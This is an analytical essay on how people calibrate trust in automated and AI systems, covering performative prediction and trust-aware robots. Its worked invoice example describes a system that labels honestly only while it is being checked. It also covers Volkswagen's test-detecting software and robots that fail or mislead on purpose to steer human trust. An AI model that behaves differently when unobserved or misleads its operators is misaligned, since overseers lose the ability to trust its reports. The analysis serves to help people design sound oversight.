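Distrust can have this effect even if the operator still uses the system occasionally. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies the "hot stove effect", in which people avoid things that went badly at first and so never correct a mistaken bad impression. Denrell proves that if people take fewer observations after a bad start than after a good one, and then average everything they have seen, their estimate will on average be too low. Earlier theory assumed that they stopped observing altogether after a bad start.

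Suppose lane-keeping holds the lane on 80% of stretches, and each driver tries it on two. Drivers who see two successes use it on ten more, and the others give it one more chance. Everyone then works out the share of successes they have seen:

| First two stretches | Share of drivers | Further stretches | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 64% | 10 | 83% |
| One success | 32% | 1 | 60% |
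| No successes | 4% | 1 | 27% |

The average estimate across all drivers is 73.6%, although the system is right 80% of the time and every driver counts correctly. Drivers who start with good luck see enough ordinary stretches afterwards to bring their estimates back towards 80%. Early disappointment keeps the samples of unlucky drivers small, so the bad start makes up two thirds of their experience and pulls the average down.

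Drivers could allow for their limited experience by adjusting their beliefs less. Denrell shows that ideal Bayesian learners, who do this, are right on average. But when the quantities involved are normally distributed, more than half of these learners end up with a belief below the average they started from. The learners as a group are still right on average because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

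High trust causes a different problem, because people watch a trusted system less. Lee and See note that trust may then continue to grow despite occasional faults. Suppose a system drifts on 20 of every 100 stretches of road. A driver watches 50 of the first 100, chosen at random, and assumes that the rest went well. The driver sees ten drifts and estimates a success rate of 90%. Now more trusting, the driver watches only 25 of the next 100, sees five drifts and estimates 95%. Counting only the watched stretches would give 80% both times. This error arises only when failures can go unnoticed, as the Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning did. If the car jolted or sounded an alarm whenever it drifted, the driver would notice the drifts on the unwatched stretches too.

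### Learning to read a distorted confidence report

Operators may also have a confidence report, and they can learn from experience how to interpret it even when it is wrong. Experiments that Lee and See review give some reason to expect this, because a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to allow for a constant distortion in an AI's stated confidence. They recruited 200 people online and gave each 50 trials. On each trial, the participant watched coloured dots move for one second. A simulated AI then named one colour as the most common and gave its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately, earning a cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally common, so only the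 stated confidence could help participants judge. The AI was right half the time, so accepting every answer would do no better than guessing.

Li and Steyvers assigned participants at random to one of four mappings between confidence and accuracy. The table shows the typical confidence figure before rounding, and how often participants judged the AI correctly at the start and at the end:

| Mapping | Confidence when AI was right | Confidence when AI was wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
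|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the mapping could have scored 97%. With the overconfident AI, the best policy was to accept answers only above about 75% confidence, and with the underconfident one the cut-off was about 25%. Participants in both groups eventually did as well as those with the standard AI. Because they only had to answer "correct" or "wrong", a good cut-off was enough to score well. Their scores are therefore strong evidence that they learned the cut-off, but weaker evidence that they learned how likely the AI was to be correct at each confidence level.

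Even the standard mapping was not strictly calibrated. Given the distributions that Li and Steyvers used, an answer marked 70% was right more than 99% of the time. Participants in that group also needed to learn that they could trust an answer almost completely even when its marked confidence looked modest.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate the stated confidence $c_t$ into a perceived chance $v_t$ that the AI is right:

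$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The logarithms turn probabilities into log odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The number $b_t$ is baseline trust, how far the person leans towards believing the AI whatever confidence it reports, and $w_t$ is their sensitivity to the reported confidence. Someone who took every confidence figure at face value would have $b_t = 0$ and $w_t = 1$. If $w_t$ is zero, the person ignores the figure, and if it is negative, they believe the AI less when it reports higher confidence.

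After each trial the person compares what they expected with the result, $g_t$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both numbers then change in proportion to the error:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,(g_t - v_t)$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,(g_t - v_t)\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ of the Beta model) set how fast each number changes. Each rate has one value for trials when the AI is right and another for trials when it is wrong.

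A new participant with the overconfident AI starts with $b$ at 0.62 and $w$ at about 0.6. When the AI reports 70% confidence, the participant takes this as a 76% chance that it is right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, $b$ falls to 0.27 and $w$ to 0.57, using the average learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for this condition (0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity). The participant will then read 70% as 68%. They will also read 50% as 57% instead of 65%, because baseline trust affects how they read every figure. By trial 50, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in this condition and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident AI. Sensitivity had increased to between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three conditions where higher confidence meant higher accuracy.

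The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements. Li and Steyvers also argue that people learn fastest from the most informative outcomes because, with the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after errors and sensitivity changed more after correct answers. This is hard to establish with their design because the overconfident AI's errors clustered around 50% confidence, where the log odds are close to zero and the update rule barely changes sensitivity at any learning rate. Those trials provide little evidence of how fast sensitivity can change after an error.

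The reversed mapping was much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they trusted the high figures, and 44% never learned the mapping, meaning that they did not score above 60% over the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other conditions. The late average of 69% therefore combines two groups. If those who failed were right about half the time, the others must have averaged roughly 84%, nearly as high as participants with the other mappings. The learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, so they had come to trust low figures more than high ones. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped believing the figures but had not learned to use them in reverse.

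People can correct a distortion when the mapping stays fixed and they see every outcome, although many fail if the distortion runs opposite to what they expect. In this experiment, participants always learned whether the AI was right, even when they had rejected its answer, so distrusting it did not reduce the evidence they received. The mapping also did not change in response to their judgements, as it would have if the AI had adjusted its confidence to make them agree more often.

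### Learning without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed the feedback. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had the model argue for either the right answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt sure of.

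Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record persuaded 67% on the last question and the one with the bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the model less persuasive. It persuaded 38% after a good record and 48% after a bad one, a difference that could easily be chance. The other students saw a one-line hint instead of a conversation, and the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint after a good record and 6% after a bad one. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did.

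The 67% also shows a risk of learning from feedback. Those students had correctly noticed that the model was right the first four times, and this made them more willing to give up a correct answer when the model was wrong the fifth time.

Feedback may not always be necessary. Jones and colleagues cite experiments from 2000 and 2021 in which people learned which human advisers were better without seeing the right answers. They knew enough about the questions to notice when an adviser's estimate was absurd, or when a confident adviser agreed with them. Jones and colleagues had largely prevented students from learning through agreement by choosing questions for which it was uninformative. Half of the students' own answers in the first four conversations were wrong, and the model agreed with them exactly half the time whether its record was good or bad.

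## What changes when the evidence depends on the operator's response

Li and Steyvers' participants could learn to interpret an overconfident AI because its stated confidence was distorted in a fixed way. A hypothetical example shows how large the errors can be when a system's stated confidence depends instead on how closely the operator is checking it.

### A worked example

Suppose a system matches a company's invoices to its purchase orders and labels each match "confident" or "unsure". Half of the invoices are easy, and the system matches 95% of them correctly. The other half are hard, and it matches 55% correctly. The operator cannot tell the easy invoices from the hard ones, but can check any match by hand to find out whether it is right. If the system labels only the easy invoices "confident", its labels are accurate and 95% of its confident matches are right.

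Let $x$ be the share of hard invoices that also get the "confident" label. The accuracy of confident matches is then

$$A(x) = \frac{0.475 + 0.275x}{0.5 + 0.5x}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the share of all invoices labelled confident, and the top is the share labelled confident and matched correctly. For every 1,000 invoices, this gives:

| Hard invoices labelled confident ($x$) | Confident matches | Errors among them | Accuracy of confident matches |
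|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 40% | 700 | 115 | 84% |
| 77.5% | 888 | 199 | 77.5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 250 | 75% |

If $x$ is always 0.4, the label's distortion is constant. An operator who checks enough confident matches will find that about 84% are right, and can from then on take "confident" to mean an 84% chance of being right.

Now suppose that $x$ is 0 while the operator is checking and 1 once checking stops. The operator checks confident matches for a month, finds that 95% are right, and reasonably decides to accept them unchecked. The operator then expects about 50 errors in every 1,000 accepted matches but gets 250. Checking for a second month before stopping would only have made the operator more confident that 95% of unchecked matches would be right.

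The system still matches 75% of invoices correctly, as it did before, and only the meaning of the label has changed. Two of the four premises behind learning by observation fail here. The display no longer follows a rule independent of the operator, and the matches the operator checked are not a fair sample of those accepted later.

An alert operator has one clue without checking any matches, because the share labelled confident jumps from half to all. But the same jump would occur if suppliers had started sending clearer invoices, so the clue is useful only to someone who knows that the mix of invoices has not changed.

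### Calibrated trust as a fixed point

The operator might check at random instead, so that the system cannot foresee which matches will be checked. Suppose it can still respond to how often the operator checks, and that $x$ equals 1 minus the checking rate. Let $t$ be the operator's trust, measured here as their estimate of the chance that a confident match is right, and let them check confident matches at a rate of $1-t$. Then $x$ equals $t$, and trust is calibrated when

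$$t = \frac{0.475 + 0.275t}{0.5 + 0.5t}$$

This rearranges to $t^2 + 0.45t - 0.95 = 0$, whose only positive solution is about 0.775. Trust at that level produces an equal accuracy, so it is a fixed point.

An operator who keeps revising their trust to match accuracy will quickly reach a stable level. If they start at 95% trust, they check one confident match in twenty, and accuracy falls to 75.5%. When they notice this and lower their trust to 75.5%, they check more and accuracy rises to 77.8%. The next revision brings accuracy to 77.5%, where it stays.

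On Lee and See's graph, this operator is on the diagonal, with neither overtrust nor distrust. But the labels are now much less useful for deciding which matches to check. Honest labels separate matches with a 95% chance of being right from matches with a 55% chance, and account for 21% of the variation in whether matches are right. At the fixed point, the "confident" label covers 89% of invoices, and matches with that label are right 77.5% of the time, compared with 75% for all matches. The labels then account for only 2.7% of the variation.

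Suppose the operator checks every unsure match and 22.5% of the confident ones. These 312 checks per 1,000 invoices find about 95 of the 250 errors. If the labels reflected the system's actual confidence, the operator could find about 140 errors with the same number of checks by checking only unsure matches.

### The argument, premise by premise

The example is an instance of a more general argument:

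1. An operator calibrates trust in a report by checking some of the cases it covers.
2. These checks show how accurate the report is at the operator's current rate of checking.
3. An operator who comes to trust the report checks it less.
4. The report becomes less accurate when the operator checks less.

It follows that the operator makes their own estimate out of date by acting on it. They can be calibrated only at a fixed point, if there is one. To conclude that calibration is not enough, one more premise is needed:

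5. The report is less informative at the fixed point than it could have been.

The first two premises are close to truisms, although some errors become known without a check, such as when a supplier who has not been paid complains.

The link between trust and checking is more open to dispute. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) describes it as an implicit assumption of the research that followed Lee and See, and cites findings that suggest reliance depends more on recent errors and contextual cues than on stable trust. If an operator routinely checks 30% of confident matches, whatever they think of the system, $x$ stays at 0.7 and accuracy at 78.5%. This removes the circularity and gives the operator a fixed accuracy to learn, though the labels are still poor.

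Whether reports get worse when people stop checking is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on whether the system gains from being relied on. If $x$ instead equalled the checking rate, the labels would become more honest as the operator trusted them more, like the junior colleague who works harder when trusted. Trust would settle at 92%, and the labels would be almost as informative as honest ones. A response-dependent system is therefore not always bad, but operators cannot tell from their calibration which kind they have.

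### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the mathematics, traces economists' concern about this kind of circularity to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, some forecast must equal the outcome it causes.

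The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal. In the invoice example, the forecast is the operator's trust and the outcome is the accuracy of confident matches. The line runs from 95% at zero trust to 75% at complete trust, and it crosses the diagonal at 77.5%.

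Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model, and write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Someone who keeps retraining the model on the latest data then follows the rule

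$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

The next model is the one with the smallest average loss $\ell$, or prediction error, on the data $Z$ that the current model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a smaller average loss when each is scored on the data it would itself produce.

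One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how the stable and optimal models differ. A model predicts an event that has a 70% chance in half of cases and a 30% chance in the other half. The predictions are partly self-fulfilling. For each point the prediction is above or below 50%, the real chance moves 0.2 points in the same direction. In the likelier half of cases, a prediction of 70% therefore produces a real chance of 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where it matches the real chance. This is the stable model, and its average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83.3% for the same cases. It is overconfident, because the event then happens only 76.7% of the time, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833. Its more extreme predictions push the real chances further from 50%, which makes the events easier to predict.

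Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. The condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope changes. The invoice example converges for a similar reason. A one-point rise in trust never lowers accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so each of the operator's corrections is smaller than the last.

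With a stronger response there may be no fixed point. Suppose the system labels every invoice confident when the operator checks fewer than one confident match in five, and labels honestly otherwise. An operator with 95% trust checks less often than that and finds 75% accuracy. They lower their trust to 75%, check one match in four, and find 95% accuracy. If they keep correcting their trust, it will alternate between 95% and 75% forever, and no level in between is calibrated either. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that under strong feedback a single stable model can be intractable to compute even where one exists, but that a suitable mixture of models can be stable however the data respond.

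Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated predictions, even when the response has jumps. He also gives an example showing that such predictions may be worth little. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average and almost perfectly calibrated, but the event is then as unpredictable as a coin toss. Had the forecaster predicted 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time, and nearly every forecast would have been correct.

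This is the closest published parallel to the operator at 77.5%, except that Perdomo's forecaster influences events in the world, while the operator influences the labels they are trying to interpret. In both cases, calibration compares a belief with the results of holding it, so it cannot show what would have happened under another belief. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never count against it.

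*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates long and short survival at least as well as before. If the hospital monitored only this measure of accuracy, it would consider the model a success.

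### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose emissions were low when regulators tested them and high when customers drove them. Manufacturers had to show that their cars met limits on nitrogen oxides in laboratory tests with published sequences of speeds. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, its engineers wrote software that recognised these sequences. The car ran in a mode that met the limits when the software detected a test, but otherwise ran with much weaker emissions controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

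The engineers later made the detection more precise. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They reprogrammed the cars to start in "street mode" and switch to "dyno mode" only when they detected a test on a dynamometer (a set of rollers on which a car can run without moving). The signals they added included the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns during such a test.

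This case resembles the invoice system that labels correctly until checking stops, with emissions in place of labels. The regulators' tests accurately measured how the cars performed in tests, and more tests of the same kind would have given the same readings. In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, Yacobucci (2015) notes that neither the manufacturers' own checks on cars already sold nor the few extra tests by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had indicated a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Two of the three cars they drove were Volkswagens with the software, and these emitted up to about 40 times the limit. By then the company had been selling such cars for about five years, and the total in the United States eventually reached about 585,000.

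The case shows that a machine can perform differently under test for years without its inspectors knowing. The software responded to the test and not to how much the regulators trusted the company, so the case does not illustrate the fixed point. A suspicious regulator would have seen the same clean laboratory results as a trusting one. People also designed the software to respond this way, whereas some language models recognise tests although nobody programmed them to.

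### Learning the rule instead of the number

A defender of the classic account could reply that Volkswagen's cars had a definite capability, which was to run clean on a dynamometer and dirty on the road, and that the regulators' mistake was to leave out a condition. Similarly, an operator who knows that $x$ equals 1 minus the checking rate can work out the accuracy of confident matches at any checking rate. It is 82% if they check half of those matches and 95% if they check them all. The accuracy varies with the operator's checking rate, but the rule for calculating it stays the same, so the operator should learn the rule.

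This reply succeeds where the rule is stable and the operator can observe its results under different conditions. The operator can then even do better than the fixed point. An operator who knows the rule might check all the unsure matches and half of the confident ones, making 625 checks per 1,000 invoices instead of 312 and missing 69 errors instead of 155. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a check and the cost of an error. Either way, the operator chooses how much to check by comparing consequences, instead of just checking less as their trust rises. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several similar methods from performative prediction that aim for the optimal model instead of a stable one.

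However, learning the rule that relates accuracy to the checking rate takes more evidence than learning a single accuracy figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, an operator needs about 60 checks at each of the two checking rates if accuracy is 95% at one and 77.5% at the other. Accuracy differs less between a 60% checking rate (84%) and a 30% rate (79%), so detecting that difference takes about 950 checks at each rate. The operator also has to vary their checking rate on purpose, and someone who believes they are already calibrated has no obvious reason to do so.

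The reply fails for a system that changes only when checking stops, because the operator has no checks of its changed behaviour. They would need other evidence, such as suppliers' complaints, the number of confident labels, or the software itself. The university researchers succeeded because they used a kind of test that Volkswagen's software did not recognise. The reply also fails if the system, or the people who maintain it, revise the rule once the operator has learned it. Perdomo connects performative prediction to the 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who warned governments that patterns in past data may break down when a new policy gives people reasons to behave differently. An operator who changes how they check introduces a new policy in this sense.

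### Slow adaptation

Many systems change only when their makers release an update. When a system adapts slowly instead, operators can often still keep their trust up to date. Suppose the accuracy of confident matches falls steadily from 95% to 75% over 100 weeks. An operator who averages only the last ten weeks of checks will end with an estimate about one point too high. With ten checks a week, chance alone would put the estimate off by about four points, so the drift hardly matters. But an operator who gives old checks as much weight as new ones, like the learner in Guo and Yang's model, will end with an estimate of 85%, ten points too high.

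If the labels drift towards $x = t$, trust and accuracy will meet at 77.5%, however slow the drift is. The operator may be well calibrated throughout even as the labels lose most of their value.

The side that adapts more slowly can also have an advantage. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) study people who adapt to an algorithm that is learning from them, and show that the side that updates less often can become the leader, meaning that it chooses first and takes the other side's reaction into account. In their example, a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers gain nothing from an email that beats today's filter if the filter adjusts by tonight, so they do better to write emails that will work against the adjusted filter.

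If a system's maker updates it once a year and the operator re-estimates their trust every week, the operator is the follower, like the filter. The maker could then choose labels with the operator's reaction in mind, if it can predict that reaction. This need not hurt the operator. In one standard setting that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, both sides do better when the people being classified lead and the algorithm follows. Slow adaptation by the maker therefore protects an operator who keeps checking, discounts old evidence, and cares only about estimating the system's reliability accurately, but it does not guarantee what that reliability will be.

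### Random checks

Random checks are the best of the three remedies because they fully solve one part of the problem. If the system cannot predict which matches the operator will check, the checked matches are a fair sample of all the confident matches made at that checking rate. An operator whose checks would have shown 95% accuracy when the actual accuracy was 75% now sees the true figure.

Checks need to be unpredictable, as air-quality monitoring in the United States shows. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitors recorded pollution one day in six, which would have been a reasonable sample if polluters had not known the schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to look at the other five days and found that air quality was significantly worse. Pollution fell briefly on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued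 more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions.

The EPA drew this lesson from the Volkswagen case. A week after accusing the company, it told manufacturers in a letter that it might test any car under conditions expected in normal driving, in addition to the standard test cycles (Bunker, 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Chris Grundler, the EPA's director of transportation and air quality, told Congress "we're going to be unpredictable" (Washington Times, 2015).

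Random sampling does not stop a system from responding to the checking rate, though. The operator at 77.5% already checked at random and had a correct estimate, but the labels were poor because the operator checked only 22.5% of confident matches. Random checks keep the labels honest only if the expected penalty for a dishonest label exceeds the expected gain. If the operator checks 5% of confident matches, a hard invoice labelled confident has only a 2.25% chance of being exposed as an error, because 55% of hard matches are right anyway. If the system's maker gains one unit each time such a match is not exposed as an error, the penalty for an exposed error would have to exceed 43 units. The maker would sometimes incur this penalty for honest labels too, since 5% of easy matches are wrong.

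*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models how checks and penalties work together. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, and has populations of users and AI developers copy whichever strategies do best. Users can adopt a system without checking, refuse it, check every time, or check only occasionally once a developer has a good record. Developers can pay extra to make a safe system or risk a penalty for an unsafe one. When every developer is safe, users who never check do best because they avoid the effort of checking. But once most users have stopped checking, unsafe development is more profitable unless the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. In the model, safe systems become widespread when the penalty is that large and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally.

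Their result supports random checks backed by penalties, but in an easier case than the invoice system. Each developer in the model is either safe in every round or unsafe in every round, so a user who checks at the start finds out which. No developer behaves safely at first and then becomes unsafe once the user stops checking.

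## Systems that plan around the operator's trust

Engineers have built robots and decision aids designed to respond to the operator's trust, usually to help the operator. These trust-aware systems estimate trust from the operator's behaviour, predict how each available action or display would change it, and pick the option with the best expected result over the whole task. For example, a self-steering car could choose a route that starts with easy bends if the driver tends to grab the wheel on difficult ones, or display more warnings if the driver has stopped watching the road.

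### Planning with a hidden quantity

Systems that plan around the operator's trust usually model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of states. In each state the system takes an action, receives a reward (a number designers choose to express how good the outcome is) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the system cannot detect part of the state, in this case the operator's trust, and has to work with probabilities instead.

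Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, applied this method to a robot arm that helps a person clear a table. The table holds three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team's score depends on the object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
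|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A person who wants a high score should let the robot take the glass only if they think it has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. The threshold for the can is 67%, and failing with a bottle loses no points. The person's choices are therefore evidence of their trust. Suppose the robot's program initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust, and that a trusting person lets the robot take the glass 90% of the time and a distrustful one 30%. The probability of high trust then rises to 75% if the person lets the robot take the glass and falls to 12.5% if they step in.

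To predict how trust changes, Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people who watched videos of the arm and rated their trust after each object. Ratings rose after successes and fell after failures, with larger drops when trust had been high. A model that included trust was slightly better than one without it at predicting when people would step in, but it also had at least three more adjustable parameters.

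Two experiments compared the trust-planning robot with one that ignored trust, using 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory with a real robot arm. The robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most. The trust-planning robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass with the trust-planning robot. In the laboratory, nobody stopped it from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly higher in both experiments.

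This is good evidence that the order of the objects matters, but weaker evidence that tracking each person's trust helps, because a robot that always moved the bottles, then the can, then the glass might have done just as well. The robot also never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was a mistake and more reliance could only help.

Chen and colleagues therefore simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected score of −7.8, so the person ought to step in. They also let the robot fail on purpose and cut the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The best plan was to reach for the can first to test the person's trust. If the simulated person stepped in, the robot had no need to lower their trust. If they let it continue, it failed on purpose with the bottles before reaching for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9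 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to move the glass themselves. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust.

Chen and colleagues describe the robot's deliberate failures with the bottles as calibrating the person's trust to its abilities. The person does end up distrusting a robot that breaks glasses, but the robot could handle the bottles well. A person who trusted it with each object separately would learn something false about the bottles and nothing about the glass, so the plan works only because people's trust lacks functional specificity. The plan also makes the robot's record depend on who is watching, since a trusting person sees it drop bottles and a wary one does not. Chen and colleagues did not test planned failures on people. They also assume that people will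 not expect the robot to deceive them, which may no longer hold once people hear about the method.

### Advice chosen to be reversed

How a trust-aware robot behaves depends heavily on what its designers believe distrustful people do. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, compare two such beliefs in a simulation without human participants. A simulated person and robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which prevents most of the harm but slows the search. With the weights that Guo and colleagues gave to injury and lost time, the costs are:

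| | Person wears gear | Person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

At these costs, gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

Trust follows the Beta model, with a wrong recommendation counting twice as much as a right one. The person follows a recommendation with probability equal to their trust. In the "disuse" model, a person who does not follow the robot decides only from the intelligence reports they had before the mission. In the "reverse psychology" model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

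Suppose the robot's scan puts the chance of a threat at 80% and the person's trust is one third. The expected loss is 58.8 if the person wears gear and 89.2 if they don't. If the person does the opposite of advice they distrust, they will wear gear a third of the time when the robot recommends it, for an expected loss of 79.1, and two thirds of the time when the robot recommends against it, for an expected loss of 68.9. A robot rewarded only for the mission will therefore recommend against gear, expecting the person to do the opposite. If the person instead ignored advice they distrusted, the false recommendation would never help at a single site, because it would make no difference when they ignored it and would leave them unprotected when they followed it.

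Misleading the person also helps the robot later. The threat is real with 80% probability, and in that case the person counts the recommendation as a mistake. In one of the simulated settings, a single mistake lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.29, which makes the person more likely to reverse the next recommendation. Someone who always does the opposite of what the robot recommends is as useful to it as someone who always obeys. Trust of about a half is the least useful, because the person is then about equally likely to follow the recommendation or reverse it. Since mistakes count double, the quickest way to move trust away from a half is to lower it, so the robot gives bad advice even when trust is slightly above a half.

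Guo and colleagues correct this by adding a bonus for gaining trust:

$$R_t(k) = R_m(k) + \lambda(k)\,\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{A}_k), \qquad \lambda(k) = \frac{80}{1+e^{0.5k}}$$

Here $R_m(k)$ is the mission reward at site $k$, and $\mathbb{1}(\mathcal{A}_k)$ is 1 if the recommendation turns out to be right and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\lambda(k)$ is about 30 points at the first site and almost zero at the last. If the site in the example comes first, recommending gear has an 80% chance of earning the bonus and recommending against it has a 20% chance. The difference is worth 18 points, more than the 10 points gained by misleading the person. At the last site the bonus is too small to matter, so the robot again misleads anyone who distrusts it.

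The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions in which trust started at 0.33 and the robot's scanner was accurate. Scores are negative because they are sums of penalties.

| Robot's model of a distrustful person | Robot's reward | Score if the person reverses advice | Score if the person ignores advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses advice | Mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
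| Reverses advice | Mission and trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Ignores advice | Mission only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

Misleading advice gave the best score with a person who actually reversed it and the worst with a person who only ignored it. The bonus worsened the score by 65 points in the first case and improved it by 46 in the second. The bonus only partly corrected the robot's behaviour. Calculating back from final trust with the update rule gives roughly a quarter of recommendations right without the bonus, half with it, and three quarters when the robot had no reason to mislead. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely worsened the score.

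A person who ends the mission with a trust of 0.22 is fairly well calibrated to the recommendations, since only about a quarter of them were right, even though the scanner behind them is excellent. It is also sensible for this person to reverse the robot's advice, because the robot misleads them, though it does so because they reverse its advice.

It is uncertain whether people who distrust a robot do the opposite of what it recommends. The 2011 study that Guo and colleagues cite examined reverse psychology between people. Some of Li and Steyvers' participants learned to read an AI's confidence in reverse, but that AI was more confident when it was more likely to be wrong, and had been from the start. People who distrust an honest robot have no such reason to reverse its advice.

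### Adapting only the display

Many designers adapt what a system shows rather than what it does. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) varied how much of the evidence behind its advice a robot revealed. Online participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, choosing light or heavy armour for each building. A search took three seconds in light armour, plus another 20 if a gunman was there, and always seven seconds in heavy armour. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which to wear. At the lowest level of transparency, people saw only its finding and its recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing the danger it had measured, and the highest added seven thermal images that people could judge for themselves. The images help people catch the robot's mistakes but take time to study.

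The software estimated people's trust from whether they agreed with the robot and their workload from how long they took to answer, then chose a level of transparency. Akash and colleagues fitted this model to data from 196 people and tested three adaptive versions on another 197. Always showing the images led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive versions fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both speed and correctness, and came closer to the highest when the designers gave correct decisions more weight. Adaptation therefore let designers choose a compromise, but did not beat the fixed displays on both measures. A display that switched levels at random might also have fallen in between, but the experiments did not include one.

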